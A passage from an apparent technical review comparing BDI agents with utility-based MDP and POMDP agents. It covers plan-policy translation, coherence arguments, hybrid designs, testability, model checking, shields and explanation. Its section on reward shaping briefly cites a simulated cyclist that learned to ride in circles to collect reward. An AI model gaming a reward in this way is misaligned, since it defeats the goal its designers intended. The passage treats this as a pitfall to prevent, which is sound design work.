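An agent's intentions also depend on its decision rule. A cautious agent might use *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. The worst result is −60 for the train and −20 for the bus, so this agent would intend to take the bus. Rao and Georgeff describe Phil, a politician with a safe seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat would be worth 300 and losing the race 100, and he can commission an opinion poll first. Under maximin, he intends to stand for the House whatever a poll might find. If he maximises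 expected value, he intends to commission the poll, then stand for the Senate if a majority approves and for the House otherwise. This is a conditional intention, like the assistant's plan to try the train and book the bus if the train booking fails.

In this example, Phil could win or lose the Senate race whether or not he commissions a poll, so "win" appears in two places in the tree. The algorithm treats both as the same event. Splitting the two nodes separately would create worlds in which Phil wins only if he does not commission a poll, although the poll has no effect on the voters.

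Treating the delays as independent is a simplification, since a storm could delay both the train and the bus. This does not affect the choice above, because the assistant takes only one of them and the expected utility of each depends only on its own delays. It would matter if the assistant could check the departure board before choosing, because a late train would be evidence that the bus would be late too. The designer could model this by adding a chance node for the weather before the other two.

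The translation covers a single round of deliberation. Rao and Georgeff left the question of when an agent should reconsider for later work, but they showed how existing intentions shape the decision. For example, if Phil already intends to stand for the Senate, his decision tree has no branch for the House. They suggested that an agent could use the possible worlds to reason about how its intentions fit together, switch to a decision tree to deliberate, and then switch back. This requires the complete tree, with every probability and payoff.

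### From a policy to plans

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, translate plans into policies and policies into plans. They assume that the MDP agent and the BDI agent have the same states, actions and transition probabilities. The MDP agent uses rewards only to find a policy, and the BDI agent uses desires only to arrive at intentions, so they compare policies with intentions. Their plans are linear, each a sequence of actions intended to lead through a particular sequence of states. A plan *obeys* a policy if the policy prescribes the plan's next action in every state along the way.

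To derive a plan from a policy, a program starts in the current state and follows the policy, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome. It stops when it reaches a local maximum, a state with a higher value than those around it. This state becomes the intention, and the actions that led there become the plan.

The best policy for the booking problem was to try the train and book the bus if that failed. A train booking succeeds with probability 0.8, so the program assumes success and produces the plan "book the train", which omits the bus because a linear plan has no branches. Running the program again from the state in which the train booking has failed produces a second plan, "book the bus", and with enough such plans the agent can reproduce the whole policy. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) describes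 an algorithm by Pereira and colleagues (2008) that does this for POMDPs and writes a rule for every contingency. If the model changes, somebody has to solve the POMDP and extract the rules again.

Simari and Parsons acknowledge that this direction has little practical value, since an agent with an optimal policy can simply follow it. They were more interested in when a BDI agent's own plans would obey the optimal policy. Their first two propositions give sufficient conditions:

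- *Proposition 1* applies when the agent can observe the state and every action has exactly one outcome. Deliberation must always select the intention with the highest reward, and means-end reasoning must always select the plan with the highest reward.
- *Proposition 2* allows actions with several possible outcomes. Deliberation and means-end reasoning must then both maximise expected utility.

Both propositions also require the two agents to break ties in the same way. A third proposition extends the result to POMDPs by treating each probability distribution over states as a state.

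The booking problem shows that Proposition 2 holds only if "maximise expected utility" is read broadly. The best policy tries the train first, which is worth 128 because the bus is available as a fallback. A linear plan has no fallback, so "book the train" is worth only 104, while "book the bus" is worth 120. An agent that selects the linear plan with the highest expected utility therefore books the bus and departs from the best policy. To follow that policy, the agent has to take into account what it would do if a plan failed when it calculates the plan's value, which amounts to solving the MDP.

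Simari and Parsons use Proposition 2 to explain why BDI agents have trouble behaving optimally. A classic BDI agent selects an intention and then works out how to achieve it. To behave optimally, it must therefore select the best intention before examining each one's cost or chance of success.

Suppose attending the meeting in person is worth £200 to the principal and joining by video is worth £150. An assistant that deliberates on these values alone chooses attendance in person. It then uses means-end reasoning and finds that the best way to get there is the train, with an expected utility of 130. The video call is free and reliable, so it would have been better by 20, but the assistant has already ruled it out. The assistant could avoid this mistake by estimating the cost of each goal before choosing, but it would then have to do some means-end reasoning for goals that it rejects.

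Their propositions show that a set of intentions can match an optimal policy, so they do not regard the BDI design as inherently suboptimal. In practice, programmers write plans from their knowledge of the problem, and performance suffers where that knowledge leads to plans that differ from an optimal policy.

### From plans to a policy

To translate in the reverse direction, the program gives rising values to the states along a plan. In Simari and Parsons's example, a plan with a utility of 1 leads from a starting state through one intermediate state to the goal. These three states get the values 1, 2 and 3, and all other states get 0. For the trip, the values could be 1 at home, 2 at the station and 3 on the train. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest value will then carry out the plan.

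At this point the agent has no guidance if it leaves the path, for example if the principal goes to the wrong station, so the program runs value iteration to assign values to the remaining states. The designer can stop this at any time and still have a usable policy. After only a few rounds, an agent that has left the path returns to it by the shortest route, even if going directly to the goal would be faster. More rounds reduce this inefficiency.

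If there are several plans, the program numbers their steps consecutively, so a plan that follows a two-step plan starts at 3. It multiplies each number by the plan's utility. Simari and Parsons's proof relies on these values rising throughout, but they may fall if a valuable plan comes first. For example, a two-step plan with a utility of 10 gets 10 and 20, and a following two-step plan with a utility of 1 gets only 3 and 4.

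Using the values as rewards also carries the risk that the agent could go home from the station, set out again and collect the same reward repeatedly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discuss this problem in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), citing a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. They solve it by basing the extra reward on the change in value between one state and the next, so that a round trip earns nothing overall.

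A program can also translate a BDI agent into a policy more directly, by computing what the agent would do in every possible state and recording each action. This needs no rewards, but Simari and Parsons point out that it takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP.

Simari and Parsons saw more practical promise in using plans to divide up a large problem. A BDI plan for crossing a building might specify only which rooms to pass through, and the agent could then solve a small MDP for each room. Suppose there are 1,000 states in ten rooms of 100, and the work in each sweep of value iteration grows with the square of the number of states. A sweep of the whole building takes a million units of work, while sweeping all ten rooms separately takes 100,000. The policy may be worse if the best route passes through a room that the plan leaves out. They had not yet tested this idea when they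 proposed it.

### Is every agent really a utility maximiser?

It is tempting to conclude that every agent is "really" a utility maximiser, whatever its program looks like. One version of this claim is true but trivial. Take any program that responds to each possible history of events with a particular action. For a complete history *h*, define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the program would take, and 0 otherwise.

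A utility function can assign 1 if an agent always does what a given program would do, and 0 otherwise. That program is then certain to get a utility of 1, and no other program can do better. Rohin Shah makes this point in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) and notes that it applies even to a robot that constantly twitches.

The BDI assistant that tried the train, then the flight and then the bus had an expected score of 119.6, while the best policy scored 128. With a utility function built in this way from its own behaviour, the same assistant gets the maximum score of 1. An assistant that always buys tickets to the wrong city would also get 1 with a function built from its behaviour. Since the construction fits any behaviour, it cannot help anyone predict what an agent will do. Anyone writing the function down would already have to know how the program acts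 in every situation.

The function also doesn't describe how the program works. The BDI assistant goes down a list of plans and never compares expected utilities. If a programmer moves the bus above the flight, the assistant will take the bus when the train booking fails. Its old utility function gives this behaviour a 0, so somebody has to construct a new function to fit the new program. The utility-based assistant's function, £200 for a punctual arrival less the fare, stays the same when fares change or a new service opens, so a programmer can use it to predict what the assistant will do next.

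Some BDI agents don't fit the claim if utilities can depend only on outcomes the principal cares about, such as the fare and the arrival time. The single-minded assistant kept its train reservation when the fare rose to £75, although the bus was then better by 5. Suppose it would have booked the bus if it had been choosing for the first time. The fares and probabilities are the same in both cases, so a utility function over fares and arrival times can explain both choices only if it rates the train and the bus as exactly equal.

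A defender of the claim could explain why the assistant kept its reservation by including the £8 cost of comparing the options again. This is reasonable if the assistant really incurs that cost. The defender could instead say that the assistant values keeping reservations for its own sake. But if any pattern of behaviour can count as something an agent values, the claim is trivial again.

### The case for coherence

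*Coherence arguments* try to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste things it wants. A well-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017). In the simplest example, an assistant with circular preferences prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the flight and the flight to the train. If it will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one it prefers, then after three exchanges it has its original ticket back and is £3 poorer.

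Few programs would meet a trader who would exploit them this way, but inconsistent choices can waste money even without one. Suppose two programmers wrote different parts of the assistant's plan library. On Monday the assistant pays £60 extra for a service that raises the chance of a punctual arrival by 25 percentage points. On Tuesday it refuses to pay £40 extra for the same improvement. If it had refused on Monday and paid on Tuesday, the principal could have expected just as many punctual arrivals and saved £20. The first choice makes sense only if a punctual arrival is worth at least £240, and the second only if it is worth at most £160. An assistant that used any single value for both trips would have avoided the waste.

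Katja Grace argues in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021) that losses of this kind give designers, and agents that can modify themselves, a reason to remove inconsistencies. An agent that does not start out as a utility maximiser may therefore become more like one over time.

Elliott Thornley objects in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people usually cite do not show that an agent will lose anything by violating their axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed only that preferences that satisfy their axioms have a utility representation. Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

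When the principal can say only that punctuality is worth between £100 and £300, the assistant cannot rank the two services on either day, so it may pay the extra £60 on Monday. If it does so knowing about Tuesday's trip, it turns down the option of saving the £60 on Monday and paying £40 on Tuesday. Refusing to pay on Tuesday would then leave the principal £20 worse off than that option, however much punctuality is worth. Thornley's rule therefore requires the assistant to pay the £40.

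The rule prevents the loss but makes the assistant look more like a utility maximiser. Its two choices are now consistent with valuing punctuality at any amount from £240 up. The principal never expressed such a value, and the assistant could just as well have saved the money on Monday.

Coherence arguments are therefore more useful for checking a program than for describing how it works. The choices on Monday and Tuesday reveal a fault in the plan library even if nobody can say exactly what punctuality is worth. But passing the check does not show that a program contains a utility function, or that any utility function it contains is the right one.

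### Filling the gaps in a team's plan

The two designs can be combined without completely translating one into the other. In *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2005), people write a team's plans, and a POMDP is used only to assign roles to its members. Finding the best policy for a whole team under uncertainty is intractable for all but small problems, but fixing everything except the roles leaves far fewer policies to search.

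In one test, a team of helicopters had to carry cargo through enemy territory along one of three routes. Using more helicopters to scout the routes made the mission safer but left fewer to carry cargo. Scouts could be lost without the others noticing.

The BDI plans made the calculation faster in two ways. In a standard team POMDP, each agent's action depends on everything it has observed so far. A BDI agent acts on its current beliefs, so the program can treat different histories as the same if they lead to the same beliefs. With seven helicopters, this made the calculation 12 times faster. The plan hierarchy also let the program estimate the highest possible score for a whole group of role assignments and discard the group if it had already found an assignment with a higher score. It could make this estimate quickly by assuming that no helicopter would fail.

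Nair and Tambe compared their hybrid method with an MDP that assumed the agents could see everything, and with a simpler method that ignored uncertainty. With six helicopters, the simpler method sent one scout along the shortest route, while the MDP sent two along the longest and safest route. The hybrid also sent two scouts along that route, plus a third along another in case the transports failed to notice that the first two were lost. It delivered the most transports, about 3.5 on average. Nair and Tambe could no longer use the original simulator, so they scored all three methods in the model that the hybrid optimises, which makes its lead unsurprising.

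They also tested the hybrid with an inaccurate model. It did as well as before when the assumed failure rate on one route was between 15% too low and 10% too high. With a 25% error, it delivered about 2.6 transports, still more than the 2.0 delivered by the method that ignored uncertainty.

The second test used an independent simulator of a city after a disaster. Five fire engines had to put out two fires, and five ambulances then had to rescue five civilians. Nair and Tambe's formula gives 839,808 possible assignments for this case, because the number of ambulances sent to each fire can depend on how many civilians the fire engines find there. The hybrid competed against three researchers who knew the simulator and had no time limit.

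When the civilians were equally likely to be near either fire, an average of 1.95 died under the hybrid's assignment and 2.55 under one researcher's, though another researcher came close to the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage was larger when most civilians were likely to be at the first fire. It averaged 1.54 deaths, while the MDP, which chose the same assignment as one of the researchers, averaged 1.98. The hybrid sent two ambulances to the fire with a single civilian. All three researchers sent only one, which could not complete the rescue alone.

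Nair and Tambe conclude that their method performs at or near the level of human experts. Their test involved only three people and one layout, which is limited support for that claim, but it does show that probabilities can improve a plan people have written. The hybrid's advantage over the MDP also suggests that modeling what the agents cannot see helps.

### A probabilistic planner inside a BDI agent

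Other hybrids keep the BDI loop for managing goals and use a POMDP planner to choose actions. *A BDI Agent Architecture for a POMDP Planner* (Rens, Ferrein and van der Poel, 2009) describes an agent in which each goal has its own reward function and a program that outlines how to pursue it. The agent estimates each goal's value by looking a few steps ahead, stacks the goals in order of value and pursues the top one. If that goal becomes impossible, the agent moves to the next one without recalculating all the values.

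AgentSpeak⁺, which Rens and Moodley describe, uses the planner more sparingly. The programmer writes ordinary AgentSpeak plans and marks the steps where the best action is hard to know in advance. When the agent reaches one, the planner suggests an action.

Rens and Moodley's own agent has a different way of managing goals. Each goal *g* has a desire level D(g), which increases while the agent is busy with other things:

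D(g) ← D(g) + W(g) × (1 − σ(g))

Here W(g) is the importance the designer gives the goal, and σ(g) is how well the present situation satisfies it, from 0 to 1. A neglected goal becomes steadily more urgent until it becomes an intention. The agent keeps its current intentions until it has satisfied them or they have taken too long, so it doesn't keep switching between goals. While the travel assistant was booking the trip, an unfiled expenses claim would become more urgent without interrupting the booking.

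The agent can have several intentions at once. It chooses actions by looking a few steps ahead and maximising how well it expects to satisfy all its intentions, weighted by importance, minus a penalty for the actions. The BDI part selects the goals that enter this utility calculation.

Rens and Moodley ran ten trials for each setting in two small simulations. In the first, the agent had 100 actions to visit the corners of a 6 × 6 grid and collect 12 scattered items. With all the weight on collecting, it picked up 11 items on average. With equal weights on collecting and on each of the four corners, it averaged 0.6 items and between 2.2 and 2.5 visits to each corner.

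In the second simulation, the agent had to keep a battery pack's total voltage within a certain range while also charging the batteries. When the two goals had equal weight, it kept the pack in range 65.8% of the time if it could pursue both at once and 53.6% of the time if it had to alternate. Pursuing both at once was slightly worse when charging had most of the weight.

Rens and Moodley conclude that designers can set the trade-off between goals effectively. The grid results support this, but the battery results are less clear, because raising the weight on staying in range from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the time in range, from 65.8% to 56.6% with both goals at once and from 53.6% to 48.8% with alternating goals. They also designed a plan library to store generated policies for reuse, but did not test it. They did not run an ordinary BDI agent or a POMDP agent on the same tasks, so the results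 show that the combination works, but not whether it is better than either design alone.

### Making better use of an existing plan library

A less ambitious approach keeps the BDI program as it is and improves how it chooses among its plans. Rens and Moodley describe a method by Singh and colleagues (2011) that lets an agent learn when to use each plan, and relearn this when circumstances change. For example, an assistant could learn from experience that the train is often full on Fridays.

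What the agent learns depends on the definition of success. If the travel assistant records only whether the principal arrived on time, it will learn to prefer the flight, which is punctual 99% of the time but has the lowest expected utility of the three options. It also needs to learn about costs to choose the train.

Interest in adding machine learning to belief-desire-intention agents has grown. Researchers propose dozens of new frameworks a year, many of which use language models, according to Agiollo and Omicini's survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025). The survey sorts these frameworks by whether the learned component supports the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers increasingly treat concepts such as goals and intentions as unnecessary. They think complex systems are harder to engineer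 without these concepts.

If the designer can supply probabilities, a program can calculate the best choices instead of learning them. In *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues add probabilities to CAN, the language that recovers automatically from failed plans, so that an action can have several possible outcomes. An attempt to open a door, for example, may fail. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald and colleagues define an MDP that describes how a CAN program runs. Its decisions are those that CAN leaves open: which event to handle, which plan to select and which intention to advance. Standard MDP methods can then find the strategy most likely to complete the agent's mission.

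*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) takes a similar approach, converting programs written in a simplified relative of AgentSpeak into MDPs or Markov chains (models with probabilities but no choices). While running, the agent can also use the model to predict the results of its options and choose between them.

This type of translation is more practical than Simari and Parsons's because it begins with an existing program and needs no optimal policy. But the strategy can be no better than its objective. If the designer asks only for the highest probability of arriving on time, the travel assistant should again book the flight.

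The plan library also limits what a strategy can achieve. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) builds this limit into a logic for BDI agents, in which an agent's only possible strategies come from carrying out its predefined plans.

Leask's *GROVE* proposes a model for agents with several intentions. The agent considers every way of interleaving the steps of its plans, discards the orderings it could not carry out, and commits to the one it most prefers of the rest. In Leask's example, a Mars rover on its way to collect rocks notices another interesting one. It must work out whether it can carry the new rock as well and, if not, whether to abandon one of the others.

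The number of orderings grows very quickly with the number of plans. Two plans of four steps each can be interleaved in 70 ways, three in 34,650 and five in about 300 billion. Leask therefore also describes a bounded version that examines only a sample and gives conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course of action. If 1% of the orderings are good enough, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, however many orderings there are. If only one in a million is good enough, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it.

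## Which design is easier to predict, test and explain?

A BDI agent's next step is usually easier to predict and explain, because people can read its plans. But those plans can combine in too many ways for anyone to test every combination. The probability of a bad outcome is easier to check in a utility-based agent if its model is small and accurate, though engineers can translate some BDI programs into a form that allows the same check.

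### What people want to predict

People who ask whether an agent is predictable may want to know its next steps, the result of its work, or whether they can rule out a particular mistake. A colleague meeting the principal on arrival needs to know which service the assistant will book. The principal mostly wants to know the chance of being late. The principal's employer may only want to be sure the assistant never pays more than £100 for a ticket.

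Anyone who knows the BDI assistant's plans, their order and its current beliefs can work out its next step without arithmetic. It tries the train, then the flight, then the bus, and its commitment to a plan keeps it from switching over small changes. Predicting the utility-based assistant also requires knowing the fares, the probabilities and the value of punctuality. If the train fare rises from £69 to £71, the utility-based assistant switches to the bus, while the BDI assistant still tries the train. A policy table gives the exact next step for every state, but few people will read one with tens of thousands of entries.

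The results of the trip can be less intuitive. When one train booking in five fails, the BDI assistant falls back on the flight, so the principal is late with probability

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.042.

The utility-based assistant falls back on the bus, which gives

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

The principal is therefore late more than twice as often with the utility-based assistant. That assistant still has the higher expected score, because it spends £52 on average, against £72 for the BDI assistant, and the saving outweighs the extra lateness. The utility-based assistant already has the probabilities needed for this calculation, but somebody has to collect them for the BDI assistant.

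Neither calculation answers the employer's question, because an assistant that nearly always buys a cheap ticket may still buy one for £500 in some rare situation. Ruling that out requires considering every way the program could run, however unlikely.

### How many ways a plan library can run

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes an agent with three plans for getting home. The agent takes the train if one is due, cycles if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, and can always try the bus. On a wet day it might walk to the station, find the trains delayed and try the bus instead. If the buses are on strike but the rain has stopped by then, it cycles home. Each step follows from a short, readable plan, but few people reading the plans would predict this sequence.

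The number of such sequences grows very quickly with each added level of goals. Suppose each goal has two applicable plans, and each plan above the lowest level has two subgoals. A goal at the lowest level can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. One level up, each plan must achieve both of its subgoals, which it can do in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The goal has two such plans, so it can succeed in 2 × 4 = 8 ways. At the next two levels, the totals are 2 × 8² = 128 and 2 × 128² = 32,768.

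These figures assume that no action fails. Winikoff and Cranefield also did the count for the case where any action may fail and the agent then tries its remaining plans. They gave each lowest-level plan one action, and each higher plan one action before, between and after its subgoals. Their formulas give the following numbers.

| Levels of goals | Ways to succeed without any failures | Ways to succeed with recovery | Ways to fail despite recovery |
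| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | About 6.3 trillion | About 18 trillion |
| 4 | 32,768 | About 10⁵² | About 5 × 10⁵² |

The first row shows where the extra runs come from. Either plan may succeed immediately or after the other fails, which makes four successful runs. Both plans can also fail, in either order, which adds two failed runs.

The three-level program is fairly small, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, but it has roughly 25 trillion possible runs. Testing each run once, at a million tests a second, would take about nine months, and somebody would still have to decide whether the agent had behaved correctly in each. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

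Real plan libraries are less regular than this, so Winikoff and Cranefield examined a business-process system with 57 goals at the carmaker Daimler. It could succeed in 294,912 ways without failures. With failure recovery, the number rose to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions they assumed for each plan. Daimler's developers had reported that one of the main difficulties in testing was finding context conditions that produced the right behaviour in every scenario.

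An agent's result can be predictable even when it has many possible runs. Winikoff and Cranefield also calculated how often the agent would fail if each goal had three plans, each plan above the lowest level had three subgoals, and each action failed 5% of the time. Without recovery, a three-level program fails in 72% of runs and a four-level program in 98%. With recovery, the figures are 0.81% and 0.86%. Recovery therefore makes the outcome easier to predict, although it makes the agent's steps harder to predict.

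This calculation assumes that actions fail independently, so it would underestimate the chance of failure during a strike that stops both trains and buses. It also assumes that the agent always has another applicable plan until it has tried them all. If the agent has a 5% chance of finding no applicable plan each time it looks for one, the three-level program fails in 12.8% of runs.

An agent can achieve its goal and still behave badly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. The travel assistant also succeeds when it buys a £500 ticket, so the employer can't use the low failure rates to judge whether it will keep to the spending limit.

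### What tests can cover

Covering every possible run is a very demanding standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) used a weaker standard that requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. By this standard, the three-level program needs only 141 tests.

One study compared BDI programs with ordinary procedural programs of the same size. In the procedural programs, about 1% of statements were exception handlers, which deal with errors. Earlier studies of real object-oriented programs had found between 0.25% and 1%.

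| Actions or statements | Tests for the BDI program | Most tests a procedural program could need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases, though the difference is small in the first. In the third, where each goal has only two plans, the procedural program can need over four times as many tests as the BDI program. By this standard, whether BDI programs are harder to test depends on the shape of the plan library.

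Branch coverage can miss errors that depend on what the agent has already done. One test of the travel assistant might include a failed train booking, and another might include paying for a non-refundable taxi to the station. Together they cover both branches, but neither shows what happens when the train booking fails after the assistant has paid for the taxi. Winikoff acknowledges that most testers regard branch coverage as a minimum, and that there are arguments for the stricter standard when an agent's history matters.

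Neither study covers utility-based agents, but the Markov property suggests how they would compare. A policy's action depends only on the current state, so a tester can check each state once, however the agent reached it. That is manageable for the trip model with 61,440 states, and much harder for the one with 63 million. But if the state does not record the taxi, the policy cannot account for it, and testing every state will not reveal the omission.

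### Proving what a BDI agent will choose

*Model checking* covers every run without testing each one separately. A program called a model checker explores all the states a system can reach and determines whether a stated property always holds. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied it to BDI programs with a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the agent's actual code, returning to each point where something different could have happened and trying the alternatives.

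One of their examples is a car with adaptive cruise control. The agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit, but it must keep a safe distance from the car in front. They proved the property

□(A accelerate → B safe).

The symbol □ means "at all times", A means that the agent's latest action was the one named, and B means that the agent believes something. The property is that whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes it is at a safe distance. The agent receives four yes-or-no facts: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. AJPF tried every combination, including braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

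The property concerns the agent's belief that the distance is safe. If a sensor overestimates the gap, the agent may accelerate when it is unsafe to do so without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues assumed that another part of the system correctly calculates whether the distance is safe. They relied on a formula for the safe distance that other researchers had proved would prevent collisions, and showed that the agent's additional goals did not make it ignore the formula's result.

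An engineer could similarly prove that the travel assistant pays for a ticket only when it believes the fare is at most £100. Attempting the proof would catch a forgotten recipe that pays without checking the price. The proof would not protect the principal if the assistant's fare information were a day old and the ticket now cost £500.

Dennis and colleagues argue for verifying the agent's choices, because no proof can cover everything that might happen in the world. They ask whether the agent would ever deliberately choose something it believes to be unsafe, which one could also reasonably ask about a human operator. An engineer can then combine a proof about the agent's choices with stated assumptions about the world.

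In one example, a simulated robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a trapped person. A model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Concluding that the robot will actually find the person requires assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Anyone can inspect these assumptions and decide whether they are reasonable, whereas the assumptions inside a detailed model of the whole system are easy to miss.

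AJPF's main drawback was its speed. For a program that controlled a group of satellites, one check covered 1,381 states in 18 minutes and another 3,333 states in 65 minutes. AJPF is slow because it executes the real program and has to try different combinations of inputs. Computers have become faster since 2013, but each additional input still multiplies the number of combinations.

Researchers still verify BDI agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends these agents partly because engineers can verify their code before deployment without slowing the agent down. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) notes that AJPF explores the whole state space again for each property. It reports much better performance than an earlier method by using Storm, a model checker that can also handle probabilities.

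### Calculating the risk

Engineers often need to know a limit on how likely an event is. For example, Dennis and colleagues wanted to be able to prove that if sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent avoids believing it has reached a bad state. *Probabilistic model checking* produces such results.

For a utility-based agent, the method starts from the MDP. Once the designer fixes a policy π, there are no choices left to make, and the probability x(s) of eventually reaching a bad outcome from state *s* satisfies

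x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × x(s′).

The value of x is 1 in the bad states and 0 in states from which the agent can no longer reach a bad state. The model checker solves these equations for all other states. In the booking problem, this calculation produced the 10% probability that the utility-based assistant would make its principal late.

The checker can also find the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. If the assistant must book something, the chance of lateness ranges from 1%, when it books the flight immediately, to 30%, when it books the bus immediately. An engineer who can accept a 30% risk therefore does not need to know which policy the agent will use.

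Archibald and colleagues' translation of CAN programs into MDPs allows the same calculation for BDI agents. Their method encodes the program in bigraphs, a notation for systems whose parts can be nested and linked. A tool generates the states the program can reach, and PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, calculates the probabilities. If the programmer has not fixed the order of the train, flight and bus plans, the result is again a range from 1% to 30%.

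These results are accurate only if the probabilities in the model are. If the bus is on time in 40% of cases instead of the assumed 70%, the utility-based assistant makes its principal late 16% of the time, although the model checker reports 10%. AJPF's proof about the agent's choices does not depend on such estimates, but it cannot show how often the principal will be late.

### When the policy is a neural network

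A *neural network* calculates an action from a description of the state, using numbers called weights that it learned in training. Designers use networks when a table of states would be too large. A network contains no readable plans and no line of code that corresponds to a rule such as "do not accelerate unless the distance is safe".

If the problem has a manageable number of states, an engineer can still check the network's behaviour. *COOL-MC*, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues presented in 2022, queries the network for its action in each state that the policy can reach, then passes the resulting ordinary MDP policy to a model checker. This establishes what the network does in the model but doesn't explain why.

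Many networks take continuous inputs such as speed and distance, so an engineer cannot list all the states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reluplex* (2017), using networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers had first stored the system's policy in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. Each network had 300 internal units that could be active or inactive, giving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The Reluplex method avoids examining most of these combinations. It proved some properties for whole ranges of inputs, such as all cases in which another aircraft is far away and much slower, and found inputs that violated other properties.

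The networks in that study were tiny by current standards, and proofs become much harder as networks grow. The engineer also has to state each property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. A property about what the agent believes or intends has no clear meaning for such a network, because no part of the network is labelled as a belief or an intention.

Another way to rule out bad actions is a *shield*, a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any it rates as too dangerous. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) developed shields that still work when observations arrive late, and tested shields in simulated cars.

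In the booking problem, a shield could forbid any action with more than a 20% risk of lateness, even if the agent chooses well afterwards. It would block the bus, which has a 30% risk, but allow the assistant to try the train. If that booking failed, the assistant would have to take the flight. The overall risk would fall from 10% to 4.2%, and the expected score from 128 to 119.6. The engineer can calculate this without examining the policy, so the shield works whether the policy is a network or a table. The risk estimates still depend on the model.

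### Explaining a choice

Suppose the train booking has failed, the assistant has bought a bus ticket, and the principal asks why. A BDI program can record the goal, the plan it selected and the beliefs that made the plan applicable. This record can show that the principal needed to reach Manchester and that the train booking had failed. But it does not explain why the program chose the bus over the flight, and in many BDI programs the only reason is that the programmer put the bus plan first.

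Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed a fuller method in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021). In the paper's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop, each with different requirements and advantages. The agent also has *valuings*, which record its preferences, such as better coffee or a lower price. When somebody asks why the agent took an action, the program searches its tree of goals and plans for beliefs that ruled out alternatives, goals that the action served, and valuings that favoured the chosen option. It can also report links between steps, such as going to the shop to buy coffee there.

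For the trip, such an explanation might be, "The train booking failed, and the bus was cheaper than the flight." The first half states a belief and the second a valuing. The explanation is accurate only if the program used that valuing to choose. A programmer could attach the same sentence to a bus plan that the agent selected because it came first in the file.

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested the method with people in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023). Survey participants read about a phone assistant that had unexpectedly bought its user a bus ticket home, then assessed several explanations. They were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings and least likely to prefer those with links between steps. The results also suggested that explanations with only one factor were too short. The survey measured what people thought of the explanations,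 not whether the explanations helped them predict what the assistant would do next.

The preference for valuings is a good sign for utility-based agents, which already represent in detail what makes one option better than another. For the original choice between the train and the bus, the assistant could say, "The train costs £40 more, but the better chance of arriving on time is worth £50 to you." The £50 comes directly from the calculation 0.25 × £200.

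A sequence of choices is harder to explain, because a single value summarises many possible futures. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Their agent keeps a separate total for each type of reward. When train bookings can fail, trying the train first has an expected punctuality value of 180 and an expected fare of 52, while booking the bus immediately gives 140 and 20. The assistant can then explain that the train is better by 40 on punctuality and worse by 32 on price. It would still have to describe the fallback so that the principal could understand where the 180 comes from.

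### Intentions in agents that store none

People often want to know whether an agent meant to cause an outcome, especially after it causes harm. A BDI agent has a list of intentions that an investigator can inspect. A utility-based agent usually stores only probabilities, utilities and perhaps a policy, so researchers have tried to define its intentions in terms of its choices.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under their definition, an outcome was part of an agent's reason for an action if the agent would have had no reason to choose that action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

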